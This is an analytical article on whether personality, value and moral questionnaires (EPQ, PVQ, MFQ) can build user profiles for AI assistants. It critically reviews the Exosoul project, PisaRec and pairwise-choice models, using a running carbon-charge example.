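# Personality, Values and Moral Heuristics as Inputs to AI Systems That Model Their Users

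## What personality, value and moral questionnaires measure

An AI system that works for one person, by booking travel, answering mail or giving advice, needs some idea of what that person would want. Designers can give it a profile, which is a stored description of the person's traits, values or moral tendencies. A profile may draw on questionnaires, the person's choices in test cases, or their writing. Psychologists have been building such questionnaires for most of a century, usually for purposes unrelated to AI, and what a system can learn from each one depends on what that questionnaire measures.

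Suppose an assistant is booking a flight for a user named Ruth, and the airline offers a voluntary carbon charge of 20 euros to fund projects that cut or absorb emissions. Ruth is asleep, the fare expires in ten minutes, and she has never told the assistant what she thinks of such charges. The assistant doesn't know what she can afford, who is paying for the trip, or whether she believes the projects work, and no personality or value questionnaire supplies these ordinary facts. It also lacks information about her character and outlook, which psychologists divide into traits, basic values, moral outlooks and moral heuristics.

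### Traits, values, moral outlooks and heuristics

A trait is a tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way that psychologists expect to last and to show across situations. The most common model, the Big Five, consists of neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Respondents to a Big Five questionnaire rate how well short descriptions fit them, such as "does a thorough job". A rival model, HEXACO, has six traits. Its distinctive trait is honesty-humility, the tendency to deal fairly with others even when one could exploit them and get away with it. In *Exosoul*, Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues (2022) gave HEXACO items to 330 students at the University of L'Aquila, as a step towards software that would act online according to its user's moral preferences. One item is roughly that the respondent would not flatter a superior to get a raise, even if it would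 work. The students also rated statements from a questionnaire on the Dark Triad, a set of antisocial traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) at levels short of a clinical disorder. A typical statement for Machiavellianism is that one tends to manipulate people to get one's way.

Traits describe how a person tends to behave but not what goals the behavior serves. If Ruth scores high on conscientiousness, the assistant may expect her to keep a promise to offset her flights, but it can't infer from the score whether she made one.

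Basic values, the broad life goals that people rank differently, come closer to direction. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposed ten of them in 1992, including power, security, benevolence and universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided them more finely into 19, making care for nature a separate value. The values form a circle. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) explains that neighbours on the circle express compatible motives, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The circle is a continuum that can be divided into fewer or more values, so 19 is not a fixed number. The circle also summarises how ratings go together across many respondents, so Ruth may want both wealth and care for nature even though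 the two lie roughly opposite each other.

The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures the 19 values with 57 items, three per value. Each item is a one-sentence portrait of a person, such as someone who cares about protecting nature, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) collects the authorised translations, which include Amharic and Inuktitut.

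A person's moral outlook is what they think is right or wrong, for other people as well as for themselves. Ruth could value forests as a private goal and still see nothing wrong with a passenger declining the charge. Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed, distinguishes five kinds of moral concern that people weigh differently: care (the avoidance of harm), fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. An authority item in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) states that all children need to learn respect for authority. In 2023 Atari, Haidt and colleagues published a revision, the MFQ-2, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality. A proportionality item states, roughly, that people who work harder should end up with more money. On the carbon charge, someone who believes in proportionality may think that people who fly should pay for the damage,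 while someone who believes in equality may object that a flat fee burdens poorer passengers most.

A moral heuristic is a simple rule for making a moral judgment from only part of the information. "Clean up your own mess" depends only on who caused the emissions, and "Do what most passengers do" depends only on how other people act. Neither rule requires checking whether the projects work. Scores for values and outlooks describe what Ruth cares about, whereas a heuristic describes how she gets from a situation to an answer. No widely used questionnaire yields a score for moral heuristics, and researchers mostly infer them from a person's choices over many test cases.

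### Forsyth's ethical ideologies

In 1980, the social psychologist Donelson Forsyth published another account of moral outlooks. It grew out of a dispute about Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants followed orders to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Barry Schlenker and Forsyth had asked people to judge the ethics of Milgram's research and found that the judgments differed along two dimensions. Forsyth then extended both dimensions to moral questions in general and wrote the Ethics Position Questionnaire (EPQ) to measure them.

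Idealism, in Forsyth's sense, is the conviction that one should never harm others and can avoid doing so. Highly idealistic people agree that no benefit justifies harming an innocent person. People low in idealism think harm is sometimes unavoidable or justified by the benefits. Relativism is doubt about universal moral rules. Highly relativistic people agree that what is ethical varies between situations and societies, while people low in relativism believe that some rules hold for everyone. The two scores are almost unrelated, so all four combinations of high and low scores are common, and Forsyth named each one. The last column of the table illustrates his scheme with the carbon charge.

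| Ethical ideology | Idealism | Relativism | Outlook | Possible reasoning about the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situationist | high | high | Minimise harm, case by case, without fixed rules | Pay if this payment would really prevent harm |
| Absolutist | high | low | Minimise harm and keep to universal rules | Pay every time, because polluters owe it |
| Subjectivist | low | high | Neither universal rules nor the avoidance of harm is binding | Paying is a personal matter |
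| Exceptionist | low | low | Keep to the rules, with exceptions where benefits outweigh harm | Pay as a rule, but not on a trip that does enough good |

None of the four labels is enough to tell whether Ruth would pay. An absolutist might see the charge as buying permission to do harm, and refuse both to pay it and to fly. A situationist who thinks the projects are worthless would not pay the 20 euros. The scheme describes which considerations matter to a person, but the assistant also needs Ruth's beliefs about the facts to work out what she would decide.

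Some published work misreads the two scales. Alfieri and colleagues link idealism to deontology, the family of theories in which rules and duties make an act right, and relativism to teleology or consequentialism, in which outcomes make it right. *The effects of idealism and relativism on the moral judgement*, a study of social and environmental issues, makes the same link. The wording of the scales' items is evidence against this link.

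Idealism items are about harm, which is a consequence. Kant, the standard deontologist, held that one must not lie even to a murderer who asks where one's friend is hiding, while a person who puts avoiding harm first would lie without much hesitation. Forsyth (1993) contrasted Kant, who held that usefulness adds nothing to moral worth, with William James, who thought that few actions can be judged in advance of their results. High idealism also differs from ordinary consequentialism, since the original scale includes the statement that weighing an act's good consequences against its bad ones is immoral, which no utilitarian could accept. It is closest to a form of consequentialism that counts harms and ignores benefits.

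Relativism and consequentialism also differ because a utilitarian believes in one standard for everyone, to bring about the most good, and so should reject the statement that moral standards are merely personal. A thorough relativist doubts the utilitarian's standard as much as the Ten Commandments. Separate scales measure consequentialism and reliance on rules, and *German validation of three ethics questionnaires* covers two of them alongside Forsyth's. If Ruth is a situationist, an AI assistant that mistook her high idealism for devotion to rules would get her moral outlook nearly backwards.

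The EPQ had its own faults. Two of its 20 items were specifically about lying and one was about "perfect" action, and researchers kept dropping items to make the rest more consistent with one another. O'Boyle and Forsyth (2021), in *Individual differences in ethics positions*, cut it to five items per scale, creating the EPQ-5. On a common index of how well answers fit a two-dimensional model, where .95 is the usual threshold, the full version scored .78 and the short one .95.

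Their evidence for four distinct types of person is weaker. They split each scale at the sample's median, and each type made up 23% to 27% of 8,692 visitors to a research website. A median split on two unrelated scales produces groups of about equal size almost automatically. A cluster analysis, which groups similar respondents without using the type labels, agreed with the split in 89% of cases, but such methods also divide scores that vary continuously, and O’Boyle and Forsyth describe the support for the types as less than compelling. The median also differs between samples. For idealism it was 4.0 in their first sample and 3.6 in their second, so a person who scored 3.8 would be low in idealism in one and high in the other with the same answers. A profile can avoid this problem by keeping the two scores instead of only the label.

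### Scoring a value questionnaire

Respondents to the PVQ rate each portrait from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), and the score for a value is the average rating of its portraits. Suppose that two users, Ruth and Owen, each rate the twelve portraits that measure four of the values, and we compare their scores.

| Value | Ruth's ratings | Ruth's score | Ruth, centred | Owen's score | Owen, centred |
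|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for people close to one | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | +1.5 | 4 | +1.5 |
| Care for nature | 5, 6, 4 | 5 | +0.5 | 3 | +0.5 |
| Keeping to rules | 4, 5, 3 | 4 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Wealth | 3, 2, 4 | 3 | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 |

The centred columns show each score minus that person's own mean, which is 4.5 for Ruth and 2.5 for Owen. (In practice a researcher would use the mean of all 57 items.) Researchers centre the scores because some people rate everything highly. Schwartz also has a theoretical reason, which Borg and Bardi (2016) quote in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* He argues that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so researchers should measure each value's relative importance.

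After centring, Ruth and Owen have identical scores, with nature second and wealth last, even though Ruth's raw score for nature is 5 and Owen's is 3. Carl gives nature a 5 and the other three values a 6. His mean is 5.75, so his centred score for nature is −0.75, well below Owen's, although his raw score is two points higher. A centred score therefore shows where a value stands among one person's values, but not whether that person holds it more strongly than someone else does.

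The ranking is useful for the carbon charge because the decision sets nature against money within one person's budget, but the lost information may matter too. Borg and Bardi argue that a person's mean rating reflects more than a habit of ticking high or low numbers, because people who rate every value low may care less about guiding principles of any kind. Owen's low ratings could come from caution with rating scales or from real indifference, and it is impossible to tell which from the twelve ratings alone. The official scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), accordingly specifies centred scores for some analyses and raw scores for others, and a profile can store both.

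### Correlation, consistency and validity

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, from −1 (as one rises the other falls, in exact proportion) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. If three people score 2, 3 and 4 on idealism and 1, 3 and 5 on care, the correlation is 1. If their care scores are 3, 1 and 5 instead, the correlation is .50. When scores follow the usual bell curve and two measures correlate at .50, a user in the upper half on one measure has a two-in-three chance of being in the upper half on the other, compared with one in two by chance alone.

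Internal consistency is the extent to which the items of one scale correlate with each other. It is commonly measured with Cronbach's alpha, which equals *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) for *k* items with equal variances and an average correlation of *r*. Five items with an average correlation of .44 give an alpha of .80, the figure that O'Boyle and Forsyth found for idealism in their first sample. Ten items with the same average correlation would give .89, so adding items can raise a scale's alpha even when the average correlation stays the same.

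Alpha also varies between groups of respondents. Alfieri and colleagues obtained .63 for five idealism items in Italian, after adding a digital example to each. *The Theory of Planned Behaviour doesn't reveal 'attitude-behaviour' gap?*, which used the EPQ to predict environmental behaviour, reports .93 for the ten-item version. Length explains only part of the difference, since doubling the Italian scale would raise its alpha to about .77. The PVQ has only three items per value, and short scales tend to have lower alphas. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, gave it to 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. A designer who wants to store all 19 should expect a few to be less reliable than the rest.

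A test-retest correlation compares people's scores on the same measure at two different times. If three users score 2, 3 and 4 on relativism in March, and 3, 4 and 5 in September, the correlation is 1. All three changed their answers, but the differences between them stayed the same.

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its makers claim it measures, and neither consistency nor stability guarantees it. Imagine that 200 travellers rate the three nature portraits and later see the carbon charge. The charge is paid by 52 of the 100 travellers with the higher scores and 48 of the 100 with the lower scores, a correlation of .04. Even if the three items correlated perfectly with one another and the scores held for years, they would be nearly useless for predicting who pays. They could still be a valid measure of care for nature if many people who love nature distrust the projects.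 Since no single test settles validity, researchers usually check whether a scale correlates with measures of related things and not with measures of unrelated ones.

### How strongly the measures go together

O'Boyle and Forsyth ran such a check on the EPQ-5. On the same website, 3,765 people also completed an earlier Schwartz questionnaire and 8,635 completed the MFQ. The correlations below, which control for gender, show where ethical ideology overlaps with values and moral foundations.

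| Measure | Idealism | Relativism |
|---|---|---|
| Values: universalism and benevolence | .42 | .03 |
| Values: tradition, conformity, security | .17 | −.20 |
| Values: independence and novelty | .07 | .17 |
| Values: power and achievement | −.14 | −.02 |
| Foundation: care | .53 | .02 |
| Foundation: fairness | .38 | .06 |
| Foundation: loyalty | −.08 | −.14 |
| Foundation: authority | −.11 | −.21 |
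| Foundation: purity | .03 | −.33 |

The correlations fit the definitions. People who want to avoid harm also tend to endorse care and the welfare of others, and people who doubt universal rules tend to put less weight on purity and authority. But the correlations are modest if the goal is to infer one part of a profile from another. Even at .53, the highest figure, a guess that an idealistic user is in the upper half on care would be right about 68% of the time, and some of that agreement may come from the wording, because both sets of items mention hurt and suffering. At −.33, a guess that a relativistic user is in the lower half on purity would be right about 61% of the time. The .42 for universalism and benevolence combines concern for people with concern for nature, so it is poor evidence about views on a carbon charge in particular. The respondents were also volunteers who had sought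 out a website about morality.

The overlap between traits and values depends on how the ratings are scored. Borg and Bardi cite a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which agreeableness correlates with the value of power at −.57 when researchers centre each person's ratings and at −.25 when they do not. Its correlation with benevolence is .59 either way. Centring itself produces some of the difference, because a person's centred scores add up to zero, so an agreeable person's high score for benevolence has to come with lower scores on other values.

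Alfieri and colleagues review earlier research that links higher honesty-humility to higher idealism and lower relativism, but they report only the direction of these relationships, not a coefficient. In their own sample, they sorted 317 students into two clusters, and the cluster with much higher honesty-humility was also about 0.6 standard deviations higher in idealism. This is weak support for the link because both scores helped define the clusters. Random error in the answers also lowers the correlation such a study can observe. With alphas of .68 for honesty-humility and .63 for idealism, even perfectly related traits would show a correlation of only about .65.

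Several earlier studies link Machiavellianism to low idealism and high relativism, but findings for other traits conflict. Conscientiousness, which one might expect to go with respect for rules, was unrelated to both scales in one study, linked to higher relativism in another and linked to lower relativism in two more. These comparisons leave out moral heuristics, which have no standard score to correlate. But if Ruth's rule is never to buy an optional extra at a checkout, she will decline the carbon charge whatever her idealism score.

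## The case for a lasting profile built from questionnaires

A rule such as "never buy extras at a checkout" helps an assistant only at checkouts. Supporters of questionnaire profiles want a profile that also helps in situations nobody anticipated. They argue that traits and values are broad, so the same tendency shows at work, among friends and on an airline's payment page. They also argue that these change slowly, so this spring's answers will still hold next year. If both claims are true, a 15-minute questionnaire can give Ruth's assistant some idea of what she would want the first time a carbon charge appears.

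A record of the user's past clicks, the obvious alternative to a questionnaire, contains nothing about new kinds of choice and can mislead about familiar ones. *Leveraging Privacy Profiles to Empower Users in the Digital Society* (Di Ruscio, Inverardi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who cares strongly about her privacy and is buying a subway ticket on her phone as her train approaches. She declines every request for data, and the page becomes slow and hard to read. She goes back and clicks "strictly necessary", unaware that on this site the option covers location tracking and a check of her other apps. Her phone saves the choice, and a system that learned from it would infer that she doesn't mind tracking.

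Di Ruscio and colleagues add that old records may reflect old attitudes, because awareness of data privacy has only recently spread beyond specialists. This also counts against a lasting profile, since a questionnaire from before the change would be out of date. A supporter could reply that opinions about cookies may shift while the values behind them stay the same. That reply depends on how well general scores predict particular choices.

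### The Exosoul exoskeleton

Exosoul, a project funded by the University of L'Aquila, has tried to turn this argument into software. The project plans to build an "exoskeleton", a program that stands between a user and the digital world and blocks or changes interactions the user would find morally unacceptable. It could be a set of code libraries on the user's devices or, eventually, an interface on a chip in the body. For personal data, the researchers propose "active data", which carry their owner's rules and can delete themselves depending on how others use them. For autonomous machines such as cars, they propose a component between the decision-making software and the machinery it controls, so that the user's preferences can stop an action.

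In the system Alfieri and colleagues describe, a new user fills in a questionnaire and receives one of a few default profiles. When she opens a website or an app, the exoskeleton identifies the ethical question it raises and passes it to an inference engine, which answers from her profile. The exoskeleton then uses the answer to fill in the form or take another action. The user confirms the choices, and her feedback gradually turns the default into a profile of her own. The questionnaire therefore only has to give a better first guess than having no information would.

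*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) proposes a similar starting point. A user's profile can begin with default values and adapt over time, but it ranks the user's moral priorities separately for each context. Ruth would be a hard case for Exosoul's plan because she is asleep when the fare expires and can't confirm anything, so the decision would have to rest on the default profile alone.

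The project also limits what the exoskeleton may decide, using the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. In *Soft ethics, the governance of the digital*, Floridi (2018) describes hard ethics as the moral reasoning that comes before legislation and helps to shape it, and soft ethics as the reasoning that applies after one has complied with the law. In a second article, Floridi (2018) sums up soft ethics as "ought implies may", meaning that it concerns only what existing rules already permit. Whether the law should make airlines pay for their emissions is a question of hard ethics, but whether Ruth pays a voluntary charge is one of soft ethics, so an exoskeleton could decide it for her.

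Exosoul's researchers use "hard ethics" more loosely than Floridi does. *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World* (Alfieri, Donati et al., 2023) equates it with compliance with laws and accepted norms, whereas for Floridi it can be a reason to change a law. A user's belief that copyright law is unjust is hard ethics in Floridi's sense, and the exoskeleton would have to ignore it.

### The 2022 study of Italian students

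The study of students in L'Aquila was the first attempt to supply data for the default profiles. Alfieri and colleagues used 41 statements to measure seven characteristics: idealism, relativism, honesty-humility, conscientiousness, Machiavellianism, narcissism and normativism. One narcissism item is about wanting others' admiration. Normativism is a worldview in which values come from external norms, and one of its items states that maintaining law and order is a government's most important duty.

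The students also answered ten questions about how often they did certain things online. Three were about violating other people's privacy, such as using a friend's photo without permission, and three were about copyright infringement, such as using software without a licence. The other four were about precautions, such as reading a website's privacy policy before registering. The whole questionnaire took about 15 minutes.

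Internal consistency ranged from .63 to .81 after the researchers dropped three weak items each from the honesty-humility and conscientiousness scales. They standardized every score to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then removed 13 students with extreme scores. The remaining 317 students had an average age of 20.5.

The researchers formed the profiles with k-means clustering, which divides people into a chosen number of groups, *k*. The algorithm assigns each person to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. A preliminary analysis, which merged similar students step by step, suggested two groups. They called the larger group, with 210 students, "virtuous" and the other, with 107, "opportunist".

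The two profiles differed most on three traits. The opportunists scored 1.5 standard deviations lower on honesty-humility, 1.4 higher on narcissism and 1.1 higher on Machiavellianism. The gaps in idealism, relativism and conscientiousness were only 0.5 to 0.6, and normativism did not differ significantly. Although the study started from Forsyth's theory, its two profiles mostly reflect how willing people are to exploit others and how much they want admiration.

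The researchers also ran the algorithm with *k* set to four, to match Forsyth's four ideologies. The table gives each group's average scores, in standard deviations from the mean of the whole sample.

| Cluster | Students | Idealism | Relativism | A distinctive score | Privacy violation | Copyright infringement | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legalist | 86 | +0.26 | +0.32 | Conscientiousness −0.70 | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
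| Sensible | 79 | −0.02 | −0.62 | Normativism −1.09 | −0.15 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Virtuous | 75 | +0.53 | −0.11 | Conscientiousness +0.98 | −0.25 | −0.37 | +0.23 |
| Opportunist | 77 | −0.44 | +0.32 | Narcissism +1.11 | +0.47 | +0.44 | −0.30 |

The plus and minus signs for idealism and relativism match Forsyth's four combinations, though the "sensible" students are almost exactly average in idealism. The labels fit less well, since the "legalists" are high on both scales, which makes them situationists in Forsyth's scheme rather than followers of fixed rules. They are also the least conscientious of the four groups. The opportunists differ from the other three groups in privacy violation, but those three do not differ significantly from one another.

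### How much the clusters predict

The silhouette value measures how separate the groups are. For each student, let *a* be the average distance to members of their own group and *b* the average distance to members of the nearest other group. The silhouette is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. It averaged .30 with two groups and .20 with four. At .30, a typical student is 7 units from their own group for every 10 from the other, and at .20 the figures are 8 and 10. Alfieri and colleagues call both values acceptable, but by a common rule of thumb, .30 indicates weak structure and .20 no substantial structure. Many students are probably so close to a border between groups that a slightly different answer would have changed their label.

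The study used a statistical procedure to assign students to its two clusters, based on the same seven scores that had defined the clusters. The procedure chose the correct cluster for 98.7% of the students (98.1% when it classified students it had not been fitted to). Similarly, if we divided people into a tall group and a short group, we could use their heights to identify almost perfectly who was in which. The 98.7% shows that the clusters can be recovered from the scores, but not whether the clusters predict anything else.

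The evidence about prediction comes from the online behaviours, which the algorithm did not use. For each one, the researchers report an *F* value, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The groups explain a small share of the variance. With 317 people, that share is *F* / (*F* + 315) for two groups and 3*F* / (3*F* + 313) for four.

| Self-reported behaviour | Gap between virtuous and opportunist (standard deviations) | *F*, two clusters | Variance explained, two clusters | Variance explained, four clusters |
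|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 0.58 | 26.09 | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| Copyright infringement | 0.62 | 29.89 | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Caution | 0.30 | 6.37 | 2.0% | 3.5% |

If we pick one student at random from each of the two clusters and the scores follow bell curves, the opportunist will report more privacy violation than the other student about two times in three, and less caution about 58% of the time. Using four profiles instead of two improves the prediction only for caution, and only slightly.

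The paper's tables label .066 and .093 as the standard deviations for privacy violation in the two clusters, but these must be standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average. Scores so tightly bunched could not have an overall standard deviation of 1. Reading the figures as standard deviations would make the results look much better than they are, because a gap of .58 would then mean that the groups hardly overlap.

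Some features of the study make the profiles look weaker than they are. The behaviour scales contain random error, and correcting for it by dividing each percentage by the scale's alpha raises the three figures for two clusters to roughly 12%, 13% and 3%. A cluster label also discards information, so the seven scores might predict better. Other features make the profiles look stronger than they are. Nobody observed what the students did online. They reported their own behaviour in the same sitting as their traits, and someone who readily admits to manipulating people may also readily admit to pirating software.

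The choice of behaviours is a larger problem for Exosoul. Using unlicensed software is generally illegal, and using someone's photo without permission often is. An exoskeleton that stays within the law would refuse to do such things for any user, virtuous or opportunist, so a profile that predicts them is of little use. Caution is the one measured behaviour that clearly belongs to soft ethics, and there the two clusters explain 2% of the variance. The study had no question about a voluntary payment like Ruth's.

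Each student answered only once, so the study by Alfieri and colleagues could not test whether the profiles last. They assume the profiles are "rather stable over time" because the profiles rest partly on personality traits, which generally do not change across years. Even if they are right about traits, students near a border between clusters could be placed in a different cluster if they answered again.

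### Privacy profiles and PisaRec

Privacy researchers had been sorting people into types long before Exosoul. The best-known scheme, by Alan Westin, divides consumers into fundamentalists, pragmatists and the unconcerned. Chris Hoofnagle and Jennifer Urban criticised its account of pragmatists, who supposedly weigh the risks and benefits of giving up data. They found that many people overestimate their protection because they don't know what companies do with their data, so these people can hardly be weighing the real risks.

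Di Ruscio and colleagues, who worked within the Exosoul project, also use three types: inattentive, attentive and solicitous. They drew on an existing fitness-app dataset with 444 questions and other measurements, and first checked whether people can name their own type. The users had called themselves privacy conservatives, unconcerned, fence-sitters or advanced users. The researchers then used a neural network to try to predict these labels from the users' other answers.

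The researchers measured the network's success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a random member of a category a higher score for that category than a random non-member. Guessing gives .50, and the network stayed below .65 for all four categories. Almost all users (96.2%) had a very similar user who had chosen a different category. When the researchers replaced the users' own labels with three clusters, the AUC rose to .83, .85 and .76. Part of this improvement was to be expected, because an algorithm had formed the clusters from the same dataset.

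Di Ruscio and colleagues give only weak evidence for their main claim that a compact set of general questions distinguishes users better than questions about fitness. Questions about the app produced the tightest and best-separated clusters, and general questions alone produced looser clusters than either app or fitness questions. The set they recommend combines the 129 general questions with six app questions they considered generalisable, so it is longer than the full set of 113 app questions. When they compared smaller groups of general questions, the best clusters came from the time users had spent on the survey and the simulator, so neat clusters are poor evidence that a set of questions captures anyone's moral outlook.

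The last step was a recommender called PisaRec, which suggests privacy settings for a user based on the choices of similar users with the same profile. To score a setting, it starts with the share of settings the user normally allows, then adjusts it by how far each similar user's choice was from that person's own average, weighted by similarity. Suppose Ruth allows 40% of settings. One similar user, who allows 50%, has allowed location sharing, which is 0.5 above that person's average. Another, who allows 30%, has refused it, which is 0.3 below. If their similarities to Ruth are 0.9 and 0.6, the adjustment is (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3) / 1.5 = 0.18, and Ruth's predicted score for location sharing is 0.58. PisaRec recommends the settings with the highest scores.

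The researchers tested PisaRec by giving it part of each user's settings and hiding the rest. Precision is the share of its recommendations that matched the hidden settings, and recall is the share of the hidden settings that it recommended.

| Share of the user's settings already known | Best precision | Best recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | .70 | below .40 |
| 30% | .80 | .48 |
| 50% | .85 | .73 |

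These results are good when PisaRec knows half of the user's settings, but those settings are a record of past choices, which the general profile was supposed to make unnecessary. When PisaRec knows only a tenth of the settings, the profile does not make up for the missing ones. The experiment varied the number of known settings, similar users and recommendations, but never ran PisaRec without profiles, so we can't tell how much the profiles contribute.

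### What Exosoul did next

A year after the student study, the project changed its method dramatically. In the 2023 paper, Alfieri and colleagues say the main reason was the "poor predictive powers" of the earlier questionnaire. They had concluded that labels such as "idealistic" or "Machiavellian" were neither necessary nor sufficient to determine how people would act in specific circumstances. They also disliked the judgement the labels implied.

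The new questionnaire consists of 13 everyday scenarios, such as whether to help a post-office clerk when the queue machine breaks down. People answer yes or no and then rate how much four considerations influenced their choice: consequences for others, consequences for themselves, personal experience, and respect for the law. In a pilot, 88 people completed it in an average of 26 minutes. The personal experience rating turned out to be uninformative, because it was above 4 out of 5 in nearly all the reported examples, whichever answer people gave.

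The researchers still wanted answers that would carry over to new situations. In *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions*, Donati, Assadi and colleagues (2024) treat a moral preference as a disposition, a tendency that shows only under the right conditions, as a glass breaks only if someone drops it. They sort scenarios into 16 categories according to which of the four considerations each one tests, and they apply a preference from one scenario to all others in its category. This generalises very broadly. Someone who would pick fruit in an open private park counts as "law defying", and the exoskeleton would expect the same attitude in every scenario that tests only respect for the law. The method also needs a function that checks whether a person's reasons fit their answer, which Donati and colleagues assume exists but do not build.

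By 2025, Paola Inverardi, who co-wrote the 2022 study, had moved further from lasting traits. In *Beyond Value Elicitation* (De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti, 2025), ten people played a role-playing game about online scams and privacy. They kept diaries during the game and discussed their choices afterwards. The researchers gave these materials to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and told it that the materials did not reveal stable traits or fixed values. The model wrote a narrative profile of each player and used it to predict the player's answers to ten new yes-or-no questions. It was right 81% of the time. It scored 68% without the anthropological background and instructions, and 51% with only the players' data.

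These percentages are rough because they rest on 100 predictions about ten people, and none of the three set-ups simply guesses the most popular answer, a method that could easily beat 51%. The model got only six of ten answers right for a player with a background in law enforcement who presented as an expert but later reported being willing to scan an unverified QR code outside a bar. Self-descriptions in a questionnaire could be misleading in the same way. All the test questions were about digital privacy, as was the game, and the players answered them only a few days after playing. The 81% therefore doesn't show how well such a profile would predict answers a year later, or a choice as far from online scams as Ruth's carbon charge.

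## The case for learning from a person's moral choices

Exosoul's researchers turned to scenarios after trait labels had failed, but other researchers started with them. They argue that people describe their own morality poorly in the abstract but can usually decide a concrete case, so a system should pose cases, record the choices and look for a rule that would produce them. On this view, Ruth's assistant should show her a few dozen bookings, with charges of different sizes for projects of different quality, and see when she pays, rather than ask whether she cares about nature.

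Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, trace this approach through several earlier projects. The best known is the Moral Machine, published in 2018, which asked people whether an autonomous vehicle should harm its passengers or pedestrians and varied who those people were. Two other groups then trained models on the answers to predict the judgments of individuals and of whole populations. In 2020, Freedman and colleagues applied the approach to kidney exchange, seeking to align the algorithm that matches donors with patients to people's views about which patients should come first. A rule pooled from many people's answers suits a public policy, but a profile of one user needs the same method applied to that person's answers.

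Keswani and colleagues also interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation, and the interviews give some support to the view that people's judgments of cases reveal more than their descriptions of themselves. One participant said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, but hesitated when two patients differed in their hours. After judging several cases, participants rated how well five general strategies described what they had done. Many chose giving each feature a weight, but they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. Keswani and colleagues learned more from the reasons people gave while deciding. The hesitation also suggests that some people form their views as they answer, so they may have no settled rule for their choices to reveal.

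### Pairwise comparison and the Bradley–Terry model

Most of these projects use pairwise comparisons. The participant sees two options, each described by the same few features, and picks one. To turn the picks into a rule, researchers commonly use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score, *s*, and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between the scores:

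P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

If two options have equal scores, the probability of choosing either is 0.50. A lead of 1 raises the probability of choosing the higher-scoring option to 0.73, and a lead of 3 raises it to 0.95. The model therefore allows for some inconsistency, mostly when two options have similar scores.

In the simplest version, an option's score is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose a person gives a weight of 0.1 to each year of life a kidney patient would gain from a transplant and 0.5 to each dependent. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents, so A scores 2.0. Patient B would gain 10 years and has one dependent, so B scores 1.5. A leads by 0.5, so the person chooses A with probability 0.62. If B had three dependents, B would score 2.5, and the probability of choosing A would fall to 0.38.

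Suppose someone considers only whether a patient has any dependents, and adds 0.5 if so. For this person, B's second and third dependents make no difference.

| Pair | P(A), 0.5 for each dependent | P(A), 0.5 for having any |
|---|---|---|
| A: 20 years, none. B: 10 years, one | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| A: 20 years, none. B: 10 years, three | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| A: 20 years, one. B: 10 years, three | 0.50 | 0.73 |

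A learner estimates the weights by trying different sets and keeping the one that makes the person's answers most probable. If someone chose A in the first pair and B in the second, the weights above give those two answers a joint probability of 0.62 × 0.62, or 0.39. Weights of zero, which amount to a coin flip, would give 0.25. Someone who counts dependents only as none or any is more likely to choose A both times, and the same weights give that pattern a probability of 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.24, which is lower than the coin flip. The learner would then lower the weight on dependents and underestimate how much the first dependent matters. More answers would not fix this, because no single weight per dependent fits this person.

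### Heuristics in the kidney interviews

People do reason this way about kidney allocation. Keswani and colleagues asked each participant to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that writes allocation rules, and to say which facts about patients should count. Participants then judged three pairs of patients aloud. A script built the first pair during the interview so that two features the participant had just called relevant favoured different patients. The other two pairs were the same for everyone. In one, which was close to the example above, participants chose between a patient who would gain 10 years and had a dependent and one who would gain 20 and had none. These patients also differed in weight, working hours and time on the waiting list. Twelve of the 20 participants chose the patient with the dependent.

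Half of the participants used thresholds or transformed a feature in some other way before weighing it. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One of them compared one child who might lose a parent with two and said that "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Several participants counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. One participant applied a threshold to the difference between two patients, setting aside a two-year gap in waiting time as too small and deciding on years of life instead.

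Other participants tallied the features in each patient's favour. One participant gave one patient three points, for having more dependents, more years to gain and a normal weight, and gave the other patient two, for working hours and time on the waiting list. This participant then added that dependents and years of life should count for more, so the tally was only a starting point.

Eight participants used a single feature to decide at least one hard case. In the pair described above, one felt stuck and decided by years of life. Another thought the pros and cons cancelled out, decided by time on the waiting list, and chose the other patient. For some participants, the importance of one feature also depended on another. Two said that dependents mattered only if they were young.

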